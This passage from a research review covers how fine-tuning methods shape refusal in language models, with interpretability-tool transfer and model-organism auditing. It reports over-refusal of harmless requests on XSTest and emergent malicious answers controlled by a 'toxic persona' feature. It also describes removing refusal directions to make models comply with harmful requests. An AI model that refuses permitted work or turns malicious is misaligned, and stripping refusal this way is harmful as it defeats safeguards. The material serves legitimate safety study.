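The researchers tested each model on harmful requests from WildJailbreak and StrongREJECT, most of them disguised to get past safety training. They measured over-refusal on XSTest, whose harmless requests resemble harmful ones. The table shows the percentage of harmful requests that each model complied with and the percentage of harmless ones that it refused.

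| Model | Training | WildJailbreak, complied | StrongREJECT, complied | XSTest, refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | none | 55.5 | 65.5 | 6.0 |
| | SFT | 47.8 | 34.3 | 59.6 |
| | Ra-SFT | 45.3 | 6.7 | 42.8 |
| | ORPO | 21.8 | 1.2 | 34.4 |
| Gemma-2-9B | none | 59.1 | 72.1 | 0.4 |
| | SFT | 44.2 | 31.0 | 36.0 |
| | Ra-SFT | 38.6 | 7.9 | 0.8 |
| | ORPO | 3.4 | 0.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | none | 51.2 | 33.3 | 17.2 |
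| | SFT | 35.3 | 7.4 | 62.4 |
| | Ra-SFT | 36.6 | 4.3 | 24.0 |
| | ORPO | 18.8 | 3.8 | 32.0 |

ORPO had the lowest harmful compliance in every model, although its lead over Ra-SFT on StrongREJECT was within the margin of error for Qwen. According to a summary elsewhere in the paper, Ra-SFT had the strongest reduction, which is inconsistent with these figures. SFT had the highest over-refusal in every model. Nguyen and colleagues treat over-refusal as ORPO's characteristic failure in Gemma, but SFT's rate there was at least as high.

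ORPO's over-refusal may come from its data. *C-ΔΘ* (2026) reports that six models fine-tuned only on refusals refused between 18.6% and 99.2% of harmless requests, depending on the model and topic. However, a lack of harmless examples can't be the only cause, because SFT had 16,000 of them and over-refused at least as much. Preference training also doesn't always cause over-refusal. In *Aligning Large Language Models for Safety in African Languages* (2026), a study of Hausa, adding DPO after SFT reduced false refusals to 11% while the models still refused every harmful prompt. But the refusals were in poor Hausa, with 94% to 95% rated low in quality.

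The amount of training also affects how much the objective matters. In *Objective Matters*, Vennemeyer, Pandey and colleagues (2026) took models that already refused harmful requests and fine-tuned them on ordinary tasks with six methods. After 25,000 to 50,000 tokens of mathematics problems, all six left Llama about equally vulnerable to disguised harmful requests. By 200,000 to 400,000 tokens, vulnerability had risen most under SFT and DPO and least under ORPO. DPO and ORPO both received unsafe answers as rejected examples, so those examples alone can't explain ORPO's advantage over DPO. But on the other three datasets, the six methods' averages across all amounts of training were within two percentage points of one another. Nguyen and colleagues used 20,000 examples, which would exceed 400,000 tokens at just over 20 tokens each, so their methods had enough training to diverge.

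### Where the refusal directions point

To look inside the models, Nguyen and colleagues computed a difference-in-means direction at every layer from 256 pairs of harmful and harmless prompts. States grow longer from layer to layer, so they divided the difference by the average length $\mu^{\ell}$ of the states at that layer:

$$\hat{r}^{\,\ell} = \frac{\bar{h}^{\ell}_{\text{harmful}} - \bar{h}^{\ell}_{\text{harmless}}}{\mu^{\ell}}$$

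If the two averages are 10 apart and a typical state has length 50, the magnitude is 0.2.

In all three models, each method moved the refusal direction away from the starting model's and from those of the other two methods, and the SFT and ORPO directions stayed closer to each other than either was to the Ra-SFT direction.

The gaps between methods are probably real. In Gemma, the cosine similarity between SFT and ORPO fell from 0.8 to 0.72 over the late layers, whereas directions computed from resampled prompts in a single Gemma model had similarities above 0.9. In the early and middle layers of the trained Qwen models, resampled directions had similarities of only 0.7 or 0.8, so gaps between methods are less meaningful there.

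This pattern doesn't fit well with the claim that the objective shapes refusal. SFT and Ra-SFT use the same loss, but their refusal directions ended up further apart than those of SFT and ORPO, which use different losses. The text a model learns to write seems to matter more than ORPO's preference penalty, at least at the small weight of 0.1 the researchers gave it.

The training loss may help explain this difference. A last-layer state has to encode the next token, and after SFT or ORPO the first token of the reply begins either a refusal or an answer. After Ra-SFT, Gemma and Qwen begin with reasoning whatever the request. If the researchers took the states at the end of the prompt, as is usual, the Ra-SFT models' states didn't have to separate harmful from harmless requests as much. This can't be the whole explanation, because the Ra-SFT version of Llama did not always reason first, especially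 on direct harmful requests, and its direction also differed from the others. Computing the directions again at the end of the reasoning would test how much of the difference depends on where the states are taken.

*Refusal geometry reflects refusal training* (Labunets, 2026) also found that the training text strongly influences how a model represents refusal. In the small language model OLMo-2-1B, the refusal direction after SFT stayed nearly the same through preference optimization and reinforcement learning. Training on refusals with more varied opening words spread the refusal signal over more dimensions. The stability across stages is weaker evidence than the effect of wording, because each later checkpoint inherited its direction from the one before.

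The magnitude of the direction differs less consistently between the methods. In Llama and Qwen models trained with SFT or ORPO, it peaked between about 60% and 85% of the way through the layers, then declined. With Ra-SFT, it rose gradually without a sharp peak. Gemma didn't follow this pattern. Its ORPO direction was strongest in the late layers, and its Ra-SFT direction had two peaks. Nguyen and colleagues suggest that Gemma differs because its developers trained it to imitate a larger model, but they did not test this.

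### Heads or MLP layers

A direction only describes a model's states, so the researchers also used activation patching, which inserts a component's states on harmless prompts into the same model's runs on harmful ones. The effect is 1 if this moves the output all the way from refusal to compliance. A positive effect means the component supports refusal, and a negative effect means it works against refusal.

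Patching whole layers had the largest effect late in the network for every method, which could happen even if refusal arose much earlier. The researchers then patched individual MLP layers and attention heads within the five layers with the largest effects.

| Training | Llama-3.1-8B | Gemma-2-9B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | one attention head strongest (−0.33) | similar effects throughout (0.24 to 0.47) | MLP layers strongest, supporting refusal |
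| Ra-SFT | one MLP layer strongest (+0.90) | MLP layers strongest (−0.44 and +0.25) | one MLP layer strongest (−0.36) |
| ORPO | effects spread over MLP layers | similar effects throughout (0.24 to 0.47) | MLP layers strongest (up to +0.48) |

Ra-SFT is better distinguished across architectures by its refusal direction than by its circuit. Nguyen and colleagues read the middle row as a distinct kind of circuit that reasoning chains install regardless of architecture. The strongest component after Ra-SFT was an MLP layer in all three models, but that layer supported refusal in Llama and opposed it in Gemma and Qwen. An MLP layer was also the strongest component in eight of the nine trained models, all except Llama after SFT.

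The other results in the table depend on the architecture. Influence moved from attention heads to MLP layers only in Llama. In Gemma, SFT and ORPO gave so many components similar effects that resampling the prompts changed their ranking. The rank correlations were 0.45 for SFT and 0.39 for ORPO, compared with 0.93 for Ra-SFT.

The method also favours MLP layers. Each layer has one MLP but 16 or 32 heads, so an effect shared among several heads looks small when the heads are patched one at a time. Limiting the search to five layers could also miss heads that act earlier. *How Alignment Routes* traces refusal to attention in twelve models from six laboratories, where heads in the intermediate layers respond to the content of a request and trigger later heads that strengthen the signal to refuse. Both studies could be right if attention heads determine whether a model refuses and late MLP layers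 produce the wording of the refusal.

It is unclear whether training or architecture determines how widely refusal spreads. In *The Channel Geometry of Refusal*, Xu, Kumarappan and Zhou studied eleven instruction-tuned models and attribute the spread to the post-training recipe, not the architecture. But Nguyen and colleagues applied one recipe, SFT, to three architectures and found one dominant head in Llama and an even spread in Gemma. Xu and colleagues measured individual dimensions of the internal states, whereas Nguyen and colleagues measured heads and MLP layers, so the recipe could determine one kind of spread and the architecture the other.

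### The claimed three-way trade-off

From these results, Nguyen and colleagues derive what they call an alignment trilemma. They want refusal to have three properties:

- Distributed encoding means that refusal does not depend too heavily on one type of component.
- Separability means that steering a model towards refusal leaves its general capability intact.
- Correctability means that small, local edits can fix mistakes in the model's safety behaviour.

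They report that no method they tested achieved all three, and that improving one consistently made another worse. To measure the second and third properties, they steered the models with refusal directions, sometimes across whole layers and sometimes at a single attention head. They measured capability with 200 questions from MMLU, a test of general knowledge.

| Model | Refusal spread over components | Capability survives steering | Single-head edits work |
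|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | after ORPO | no, after any method | no after SFT, others untested |
| Gemma-2-9B | after SFT and ORPO | yes, after every method | no after SFT and ORPO, Ra-SFT untested |
| Qwen3-8B | no, MLP layers dominate | partly | untested |

The table shows no trade-off between correctability and anything else, because single-head edits never succeeded and so no model gained correctability. Separability varied more with the architecture than with the training method. Under moderate steering, Llama's accuracy fell from around 30% to between 0% and 4% for all three training methods, while Gemma's hardly changed.

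Nguyen and colleagues also judge individual methods by criteria outside their three definitions. They say that ORPO fails separability because it over-refuses, but they define separability as keeping accuracy under steering, which Gemma's ORPO version did. They cite the extra text Ra-SFT generates as a drawback, though output length isn't one of the three properties. If whole-layer edits counted as local, Gemma after ORPO might pass all three tests, because one such edit cut its over-refusal by about a third with little effect on accuracy or harmful compliance.

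The measurements are also noisy. With the steering strength set to zero, Qwen's ORPO version scored 49.5% on the MMLU questions in one set-up and 57.0% in another. In two runs of Gemma's ORPO version under matched conditions, 18 of 256 harmless prompts switched between refusal and compliance.

None of the nine models trained by applying three offline methods to three models clearly had all three properties, but this doesn't establish that the properties conflict. The study includes no model trained on both preferences and reasoning chains, and it excludes online reinforcement learning because such training generates its own data. All three starting models have 8 or 9 billion parameters. The best evidence for a trade-off would be a method that made refusal correctable but also made it more concentrated or harder to separate from capability, on the same base model and data.

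### Refusing when a picture lacks the answer

*When Visual Evidence Is Insufficient* (Suresh, Dayal and colleagues, 2026) examines a different kind of refusal, in which a model declines a question that the accompanying picture cannot answer. It compares three vision-language models with versions of them trained by SFT, ORPO, DPO and SimPO, another preference method. The table shows the percentage of 900 such questions that each version declined.

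| Model | Original | SFT | ORPO | DPO | SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| InternVL3-2B | 13.9 | 87.7 | 83.9 | 40.4 | 20.0 |
| InternVL3-8B | 26.6 | 90.3 | 87.3 | 31.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 34.7 | 94.9 | 94.2 | 88.7 | 38.9 |

SFT and ORPO resemble each other in behaviour too. Their losses may explain this. Like SFT, ORPO includes the next-token loss on the preferred answer, so it trains the model directly to produce refusals. DPO and SimPO only compare the preferred answer with the rejected one. This grouping differs from the usual one, which puts ORPO with DPO and SimPO as preference methods. DPO's result in Qwen is an exception that the losses alone don't explain.

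High refusal rates sometimes included responses that mixed refusal with an attempted answer. These made up as much as 33% of the ORPO responses and 31% of the SFT responses from InternVL3-2B. None of the trained versions refused any of 176 requests to describe a picture, so they had not learned to refuse everything. But a request for a description is easy to tell apart from an unanswerable question. Suresh and colleagues did not test answerable questions that resemble the unanswerable ones, which would be the closest equivalent of XSTest.

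Behaviour alone doesn't show whether the four methods changed the models' routing. Telling the original InternVL3-8B to refuse when the picture lacks enough evidence raised its refusal rate from 26.6% to 65.4% without changing any weights, a far larger increase than DPO training produced. Suresh and colleagues also found a direction in each original model that raised refusal by 1.1 to 15.1 percentage points, depending on the model and instructions, when they added it to the internal states. The original models could therefore already turn an internal signal into a refusal. Suresh and colleagues did not compute this direction in the trained versions, so it is unknown whether SFT and ORPO strengthened the same signal or created another.

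## Which interpretability tools carry over between variants

One base model can have many variants, and some interpretability tools take a lot of computing to build, so researchers test whether a tool built on one model still works on a variant. They usually compare it with the same kind of tool built on the variant itself.

### Locations and directions

In *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs*, Du, Li and colleagues (2025) made four such comparisons. Their main models were Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, each with its developer's instruct version and a version post-trained only with SFT. For Llama, the SFT version was Tulu-3-8B-SFT, which is not an earlier stage of Meta's instruct model.

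The first comparison concerned where a model holds factual knowledge. The models had to label statements as true or false, such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France". Du and colleagues copied the internal state at one layer and position from the true statement's run into the false statement's run and recorded

$$\log \frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

A high value means the copied state carries the fact. Repeating this for every layer and position gives a map, and the maps of the Llama base and instruct models correlated at 0.98 or higher on all seven datasets. One dataset consisted of facts from Tulu's fine-tuning data, so the result also holds for facts the SFT version had seen in post-training. Mistral gave similar results, except on one dataset where its SFT version performed very poorly.

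These correlations probably overstate the similarity. Du and colleagues set values in the lower half of each map's range to zero, and most of the remaining values were at the subject, the object and the last token. Two unrelated language models might also agree on those positions, and the study includes no such pair as a baseline.

States copied from the base model into the post-trained model almost always worked, but states copied the other way often failed, a difference the maps did not show. Du and colleagues conclude that post-training keeps the old representations of facts and adds new ones.

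For truthfulness, they computed a difference-in-means direction from true and false statements and used it both as a probe and as a steering vector. They scored steering by the share of the possible change it achieved. If false statements start with an average $P(\text{TRUE})-P(\text{FALSE})$ of −0.6 and steering raises it to 0.68, the change is 1.28 out of a possible 1.6, for a score of 0.8. The table shows results in Llama's instruct model. For each dataset, they computed the directions on the other five.

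| Test statements | Probe accuracy, instruct direction | Probe accuracy, base direction | Steering effect, instruct direction | Steering effect, base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cities | 94.7% | 95.9% | 0.88 | 0.90 |
| Spanish words | 95.2% | 98.9% | 0.84 | 0.81 |
| Inventors | 88.7% | 92.2% | 0.71 | 0.72 |
| Animal classes | 98.8% | 96.5% | 0.79 | 0.83 |
| Chemical symbols | 96.2% | 95.1% | 0.73 | 0.77 |
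| Scientific facts | 82.5% | 80.9% | 0.62 | 0.66 |

The base model's direction worked about as well as the instruct model's own for both purposes. The same was true in the SFT version and in Mistral's instruct model.

The refusal direction transferred much less well. Du and colleagues removed it from the internal states on harmful requests, which should reduce refusal, and added it on harmless requests, which should cause refusal. They counted a response as a refusal if it began with a phrase such as "I can't". The table shows the percentage of 100 requests that each Llama model refused.

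| Model | Requests | No change | Own direction | SFT direction | Base direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | harmful, direction removed | 21 | 17 | – | – |
| | harmless, direction added | 1 | 59 | – | – |
| SFT | harmful, direction removed | 99 | 79 | – | 99 |
| | harmless, direction added | 1 | 100 | – | 85 |
| Instruct | harmful, direction removed | 98 | 1 | 36 | 95 |
| | harmless, direction added | 0 | 100 | 98 | 8 |

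Du and colleagues conclude that the base model's refusal direction has limited transfer to post-trained models. The instruct results support this, since the base direction had little effect in either test. The SFT results are mixed. Adding the base direction made the SFT version refuse 85% of harmless requests. But the removal test provides little evidence about transfer, because refusal stayed at 79% even when the SFT version's own direction was removed.

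The base model's vector may also have failed in the instruct model partly because it was too short, since Du and colleagues added each direction at its original length. Length can't explain the removal result, because removal depends only on where the vector points. The comparison of SFT, reasoning-augmented fine-tuning and ORPO showed that the training method also affects where the refusal direction points, so a direction from one variant may not work in another.

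The fourth comparison concerned confidence, which post-training usually changes. Entropy neurons, found in the last MLP layer, have large output weights but hardly favour any particular token. They make a model more or less confident by scaling all the logits together. Du and colleagues took the quarter of neurons with the largest output weights and selected the ten whose effect varied least across the vocabulary. The base and post-trained models had largely the same entropy neurons with similar weights, so they conclude that these neurons don't explain the difference in confidence.

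The test does not fully support that conclusion, because it selects neurons only by their weights. If earlier layers activate the same ten neurons more strongly after post-training, confidence will change even though the list stays the same. Recording the neurons' activations in both models would show whether this happens.

### Sparse autoencoders

A direction represents one property that a researcher chose in advance. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) instead learns a large dictionary of directions from a model's internal states, without labels. For a state $x$, it computes

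$$f = \sigma(W_E x + b_E), \qquad \hat{x} = W_D f + b_D$$

The list $f$ contains thousands or millions of feature activations, nearly all of them zero, and the function $\sigma$ keeps them from being negative. Each feature has a direction in $W_D$, and the directions of the active features, scaled by their activations, add up to the reconstruction $\hat{x}$. Training makes $\hat{x}$ close to $x$ while keeping few features active. Researchers interpret a feature by reading the texts that activate it most.

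Researchers test a dictionary on a variant by measuring how much of the variance in the variant's states the dictionary fails to explain. They can also replace $x$ with $\hat{x}$ while the model runs and measure how much the next-token loss rises.

Kissane, Krzyzanowski and colleagues (2024) ran an early test on three pairs of models in *SAEs (usually) Transfer Between Base and Chat Models*. On web text, Mistral-7B's instruct model had a loss of 1.70. Replacing the states in a middle layer with a dictionary's reconstructions raised the loss to 1.78 when the dictionary was trained on the instruct model and to 1.80 when it was trained on the base model. Setting the states to zero raised the loss to 10.37. The base dictionary explained less of the variance (61% compared with 69%), but the variance it missed had little effect on predicting web text.

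Web text is an easy test, because chat models differ from their base models mainly in conversation. On the instruct model's own answers, the loss rose from 0.16 to 0.46 with the instruct dictionary and 0.49 with the base dictionary. The base dictionary was nearly as good, but both lost a lot of information, perhaps because both were trained on web text.

Transfer failed in two situations:

- Less than 1% of states are unusually large, mostly at the start of a text or at line breaks. The dictionaries could not reconstruct these when they came from the other model, so Kissane and colleagues left them out of the figures above. Training the base dictionary on another 5 million tokens largely solved the problem, compared with 800 million for a new dictionary.
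- In the first version of Gemma 2B, the base dictionary raised the chat model's loss from 3.13 to 10.12. Kissane and colleagues attribute this to an unusually large difference between the two models' weights.

A later test, *Do sparse autoencoders (SAEs) transfer*, also finds that transfer depends on the model and the fine-tuning process, and that some individual features may transfer even when the dictionary as a whole performs poorly.

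Some features can also control behaviour in both models. In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025) studied versions of GPT-4o that gave malicious answers to unrelated questions after fine-tuning on bad advice in one field, such as car maintenance. They trained a dictionary of 2.1 million features on pretraining text and applied it to GPT-4o before and after this fine-tuning. They ranked the features by how much fine-tuning had raised their average activation on 44 test questions, then steered the model with the top 1,000.

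One of the strongest features, called "toxic persona", responds in pretraining text to speech by morally questionable characters. Adding its direction made the original GPT-4o give malicious answers, and subtracting it suppressed such answers in the fine-tuned models. The change in its activation separated the misaligned models from the others without error. Its activation also rose when only 5% of the fine-tuning data was bad, even though the model's misalignment score was still zero.

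One feature both indicated and controlled the behaviour, which is stronger evidence of transfer than good reconstruction. But the fine-tuning was brief, and Wang and colleagues say longer training might require other tools. An old dictionary also has no feature for a concept the model learned later.

### Good reconstruction in a broken model

Pruning sets some of a model's weights to zero to reduce the compute needed to run it. Tools built for the original model may not work on the pruned one, even though pruning isn't further training. In *On the transferability of Sparse Autoencoders for interpreting compressed models*, Gupte, Chhabra and Khalili (2025) removed half the weights in the attention and MLP layers of Gemma-2-2B with Wanda, a method that selects weights based on their size and the size of their usual inputs. An existing dictionary for the original model explained 86.7% of the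 variance in the pruned model's residual stream at layer 12, compared with 88.3% for a dictionary trained on the pruned model.

Gupte and colleagues also tested whether editing features could change one fact, such as a city's country, without changing others, such as its language. In the residual stream, the new dictionary did better on all three facts about cities, but the old one did better on all three about Nobel laureates.

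A dictionary can reconstruct a pruned model's states almost perfectly even when the model can no longer predict text. *How Pruning Reshapes Features* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) applied an official dictionary to Gemma 3 1B after removing half the model's weights with Wanda. Unexplained variance rose only from 1.1% to 2.4%, while perplexity rose from 64 to 34,020. A few very large components may dominate the variance and hide changes in the rest, or the damage may lie mainly in the later layers that use these states.

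Borobia and colleagues also trained new dictionaries on the pruned models and looked for features that matched the original ones. Rarely active features survived more often than common ones. In Gemma 3 with the smallest 30% of weights removed, 76% of the rarest fifth of features had a match, compared with 15% of the most common fifth. Survival did not predict importance, since removing the best-preserved features affected the output no more than removing the worst-preserved ones.

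Match rates depend heavily on the dictionaries' initialization. Two dictionaries trained on the same model from different seeds shared less than 4% of their features by the same measure. The comparisons between original and pruned models apparently used the same seed for both, which could account for part of their much higher match rates.

### Crosscoders

An SAE trained on the base model cannot list what is new in a variant. A crosscoder is designed to do so by learning one dictionary for two models. Each feature $j$ has a single activation $f_j$, computed from both models' states on the same text, and a separate direction for each model:

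$$\tilde{h}^{\text{base}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{base}} + b^{\text{base}}, \qquad \tilde{h}^{\text{chat}} = \sum_j f_j\, d_j^{\text{chat}} + b^{\text{chat}}$$

If both models have the concept, both directions should have substantial length. If only the chat model has it, the base direction should shrink to zero. Researchers sort the features by relative length:

$$\Delta_j = \frac{1}{2}\left(1 + \frac{\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\| - \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|}{\max(\|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|, \|d_j^{\text{base}}\|)}\right)$$

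A value near 0.5 means the feature is shared, and a value above 0.9 means it counts as chat-only. A feature with lengths of 1 in the chat model and 0.2 in the base model scores exactly 0.9. This kind of comparison is called model diffing.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning*, showed that many chat-only features are false positives. The original crosscoder keeps its features sparse with a penalty of $f_j(\|d_j^{\text{base}}\| + \|d_j^{\text{chat}}\|)$, which causes two problems:

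- In complete shrinkage, a concept is present but weak in the base model. The penalty for representing it there outweighs the gain in accuracy, so training reduces the base direction to zero.
- In latent decoupling, the dictionary represents one shared concept with separate base and chat features. Suppose all activations and lengths are 1. One shared feature then costs 1 + 1 = 2, and so do two separate ones, so the penalty gives training no reason to prefer the shared feature.

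To detect these cases, Minder and colleagues measure how well a chat-only feature explains what it supposedly cannot explain in the base model. They find the factor $\beta$ that minimizes

$$\sum_i \big\|\beta f_j(x_i)\, d_j^{\text{chat}} - y_i\big\|^2$$

where $y_i$ is either a model's reconstruction or the reconstruction error. They then divide the base model's $\beta$ by the chat model's. A high ratio for the error indicates shrinkage, and a high ratio for the reconstruction indicates decoupling. In Gemma 2 2B, most of the original crosscoder's 3,176 chat-only features failed at least one of these tests.

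The remedy is to replace the penalty with BatchTopK, which keeps only a fixed number of the strongest activations in each batch. This removes the penalty on long directions, and two separate features use two of the allowed activations where a shared feature uses one. Most chat-only features found this way passed both tests. They included features for false statements by the user, questions about the model's own feelings, and several kinds of request that the model refuses.

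To test whether these features affect behaviour, Minder and colleagues added them to the base model's states and ran the result through the chat model's remaining layers. They then measured how far the output probabilities were from the chat model's own. Over the first nine response tokens they analysed, the half of the features with the highest $\Delta_j$ reduced this distance by 50%, and the other half reduced it by 6%. With the original crosscoder, the lower-scoring half reduced it more. Over full responses, much of the difference remained in even the best crosscoder's reconstruction error.

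Many chat-only features respond mainly to the markers that separate the user's turns from the model's. Replacing the base model's states with the chat model's at these markers alone worked about as well as adding the best half of the features. This fits Gupta and colleagues' finding that cue-following in a base model depends on dialogue markers.

BatchTopK reduces false positives, but crosscoders can also miss real changes. *Delta-Crosscoder* (Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues, 2026) argues that narrow fine-tuning changes the states too little for ordinary crosscoders, which use their capacity on shared features. The method adds a loss on the difference between the two models and allows only non-shared features to explain that difference. In ten deliberately altered models, it found features that could induce or suppress the trained behaviour, but it only matched simpler methods that use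 no dictionary. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) makes a different design change to better find features exclusive to one model, and applies the resulting crosscoder to models with different architectures.

Crosscoders have a more basic limit for questions about routing. Because each feature has one activation for both models, the method cannot distinguish a concept that chat training created from an old concept that now becomes active in new situations, as Minder and colleagues acknowledge. Retuning an existing circuit could look like the second case.

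### Maps between models

A variant usually keeps its base model's coordinates, so researchers can copy a direction across as it is. Models of different widths need a map. Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, used affine maps, which multiply a state by a matrix and add an offset:

$$\mathcal{T}_{\uparrow}(h_A) = h_A P_{\uparrow} + b_{\uparrow}, \qquad \mathcal{T}_{\downarrow}(h_B) = h_B P_{\downarrow} + b_{\downarrow}$$

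$A$ is the smaller model and $B$ is the larger. Training brings each mapped state close to the other model's state on the same text. It also penalizes any difference between a state and the result of mapping it to the other model and back.

A map was tested by running the first part of one model, mapping its state into another model, and running the rest of that second model. Starting in GPT-2 small and finishing in GPT-2 medium gave a loss of 3.08, compared with 3.07 for the small model alone and 2.77 for the medium one. The map thus preserved what the small model had computed, but the combination did not achieve the medium model's lower loss. Going from Gemma-2-2B to Gemma-2-9B gave a loss of 3.28, worse than the 2B model alone (2.52) or the 9B model alone (2.36).

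Probes transferred between models better than steering vectors did, but the two were tested on different pairs of models, so the results aren't directly comparable. Averaged over eight datasets, a probe trained on Pythia-70M was about as accurate on Pythia-160M's mapped states as a probe trained on the larger model itself. Chen and colleagues transferred steering vectors that make Gemma answer in a particular language. These worked well for some languages and poorly for others, and vectors for following formatting instructions did worse.

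### Reading compared with controlling

Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions*, made the comparison on the same models, with criteria they had fixed in advance. They used instruction-tuned Llama, Qwen and Gemma models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. The two properties were truthfulness and whether a review is positive.

Their first question was whether one direction is best for both purposes within a model. They tested a series of directions

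$$w_\lambda \propto (\Sigma_W + \lambda I)^{-1}\Delta\mu$$

where $\Delta\mu$ is the difference in means and $\Sigma_W$ measures how much states vary within each group. A small $\lambda$ avoids dimensions that vary a lot for other reasons, which helps a probe. A large $\lambda$ gives the plain difference in means. They compared steering effects at the same level of disturbance to unrelated text, so no direction could win just by pushing harder.

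The best probes ranked a random positive example above a random negative one 96% to 98% of the time, compared with 60% to 89% for the difference in means. Steering worked best with directions closer to the difference in means. For truthfulness, a near-optimal probe direction had 21% to 64% of the steering effect of the difference in means. A good probe may therefore be a poor steering vector even in the model it came from.

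The two also need different rules when they move from model $A$ to model $B$. A steering vector is a change in a state, so the forward map applies to it. A probe reads a state, so $B$'s state must first go back to $A$, which gives the transposed reverse map:

$$\delta_B = M_{A\to B}\,\delta_A, \qquad w_B = M_{B\to A}^{\top}\, w_A$$

If $B$ represents a property along the same direction as $A$ but at twice the magnitude, transferring tools from $A$ to $B$ requires doubling the steering vector and halving the probe weights.

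Across twelve combinations of model pair and property, transferred probes kept 81% to 91% of the above-chance performance of the target model's own probe. Transferred difference-in-means vectors kept 44% to 93% of the steering effect of the target's own vectors, and this percentage was lower than the probe percentage in 11 of the 12 combinations.

The result is only a tendency. Nine of the twelve combinations were inconclusive by the criteria fixed in advance. The probes' scores were also close to their maximum, which makes losses look small. On a scale that corrects for this, probes transferred better in nine combinations. The maps came from neutral text and fitted the test texts less well, so they may have caused part of the steering loss.

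Sadeghi and Becker compared unrelated models, and variants of one base model may behave differently from those. In Du and colleagues' Llama pair, the truthfulness direction transferred equally well for reading and steering. For refusal, they tested only steering.

### When a probe works and an intervention fails

A property can remain readable from a part of a variant's state that the variant no longer uses. For example, suppose a model's state at the last token consists of two numbers, $(h_1, h_2)$. In the base model, $h_1$ is 1 for harmful requests and −1 for harmless ones, $h_2$ is always 0, and later layers compute a refusal score of $2h_1$. The model refuses when the score is positive.

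Fine-tuning then trains an early layer to also write the same information into $h_2$, and later layers switch to a score of $2h_2$. The first number doesn't change, because nothing in the loss rewards removing it.

| | Base model | Variant |
|---|---|---|
| State for a harmful request | (1, 0) | (1, 1) |
| State for a harmless request | (−1, 0) | (−1, −1) |
| Refusal score | $2h_1$ | $2h_2$ |
| Accuracy of a probe that reads $h_1$ | 100% | 100% |
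| Score for a harmful request | 2 | 2 |
| Score after subtracting the base direction (2, 0) | −2 | 2 |

The probe is equally accurate in both models. Subtracting the base direction makes the base model comply but not the variant, whose state becomes (−1, 1) and still gives a score of 2. The variant's own difference in means is (2, 2), and subtracting that makes it comply. The cosine similarity between the old and new directions is 0.71, so subtracting the old direction can fail even when it is fairly similar to the new one.

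The new direction works in the variant, but it changes both $h_1$ and $h_2$, so its success doesn't show which one the later layers use. Patching each separately would show that only $h_2$ matters.

Llama's instruct model could be a case of this kind, because the base model's refusal direction barely affected it, while its own direction controlled refusal almost completely. Using the base direction as a probe on the instruct model would help test this. If the probe still separated harmful from harmless requests, the instruct model would have kept the old signal but no longer use it for refusal. Otherwise, the signal itself would have moved.

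## What deliberately altered test models show about ordinary training

Auditing methods are hard to test on ordinary models because nobody knows in advance what the methods should find. Researchers therefore test the methods on model organisms, which are models trained to have a known quirk. The auditor, often another language model, has to identify the quirk without being told what it is.

A typical quirk is a set of false beliefs about baking, for example that a cake belongs in a 450°F oven. Developers usually take a finished chat model and add a short round of fine-tuning in one of three ways:

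- Transcript training applies the next-token loss to example answers that show the quirk.
- Synthetic document training applies the same loss to invented articles that take the false facts for granted.
- DPO uses pairs of answers in which the preferred one shows the quirk.

A commercial model would more likely pick up an unwanted trait as a by-product of training on a large mixture of subjects than from training designed to produce it. Supervised fine-tuning and ORPO gave the same starting models different refusal directions, so how a model picks up a quirk may also affect how easily a tool can find it. A method that finds a quirk in one kind of model organism could therefore miss the same quirk in another.

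### Traces of narrow fine-tuning

Minder, Dumas, Slocum and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, examined 33 model organisms with 1 to 32 billion parameters. Their method has three steps:

1. Run the original model and the fine-tuned one on the first five tokens of 10,000 passages of ordinary text.
2. At the middle layer, subtract one state from the other and average over the passages, separately for each position $j$:

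$$\bar{\delta}_j = \text{mean}\big(h_j^{\text{tuned}} - h_j^{\text{original}}\big)$$

3. Read the average difference. One technique, Patchscope, inserts it into a prompt that asks the model to repeat a token, and records which words the model then favours. Another adds it to the fine-tuned model's states as a steering vector.

Although the passages were unrelated to the fine-tuning data, 20% to 80% of Patchscope's top 20 words at the most informative position were related to it. For a model fine-tuned on risky financial advice, these words included "stocks" and "investments". When the researchers steered that model and prompted it for a joke about a barista and a physicist, it generated a recommendation for high-growth stocks.

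An auditing agent built on GPT-5 received these readings and could send the models five prompts. It identified the broad subject of the fine-tuning in 30 of the 33 organisms (91%). An agent with 50 prompts but no readings did so in 39%.

The trace seems specific to narrow training. Ordinary chat training left little or no readable trace, and adapting vision-language models to a particular field left a weaker one. In another test, Minder and colleagues compared the altered models with the pretrained base model instead of the chat model, so the difference also included the effects of all the chat training. The agent did about as well as before. A short round of narrow fine-tuning had evidently left a more readable trace in these states than all of the chat training, so success on such models is little evidence that the same approach can find traits that arise from broad training.

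### Why ordinary data weakens the trace

Minder and colleagues think the trace is a form of overfitting. If every training document is about cakes, a constant shift towards baking words lowers the loss on all of them, and there are no documents on other subjects where the shift would raise it.

To test this, they removed the shift and measured the loss again. With $P$ as the projection onto $\bar{\delta}$, the new state is

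$$\tilde{h} = P\,h^{\text{original}} + (I-P)\,h^{\text{tuned}}$$

which restores the original model's value along that one direction and leaves everything else alone. The loss on the fine-tuning data rose in all three models tested. On ordinary text it fell in the Qwen and Llama models, as overfitting predicts. It rose slightly in Gemma, but there, replacing other directions did similar damage.

Mixing in ordinary text adds the missing penalty, because a constant shift raises the loss on that text. The model then does better if it produces baking words only where they belong. Adding one ordinary sample for every ten fine-tuning samples reduced the trace considerably. With equal amounts of each, the agent's average grade no longer exceeded the level for recognizing the broad subject. However, the models sometimes absorbed the false facts less well, especially Llama-3.2-1B, so the trace may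 have shrunk partly because the quirk was weaker.

### One quirk, seven recipes

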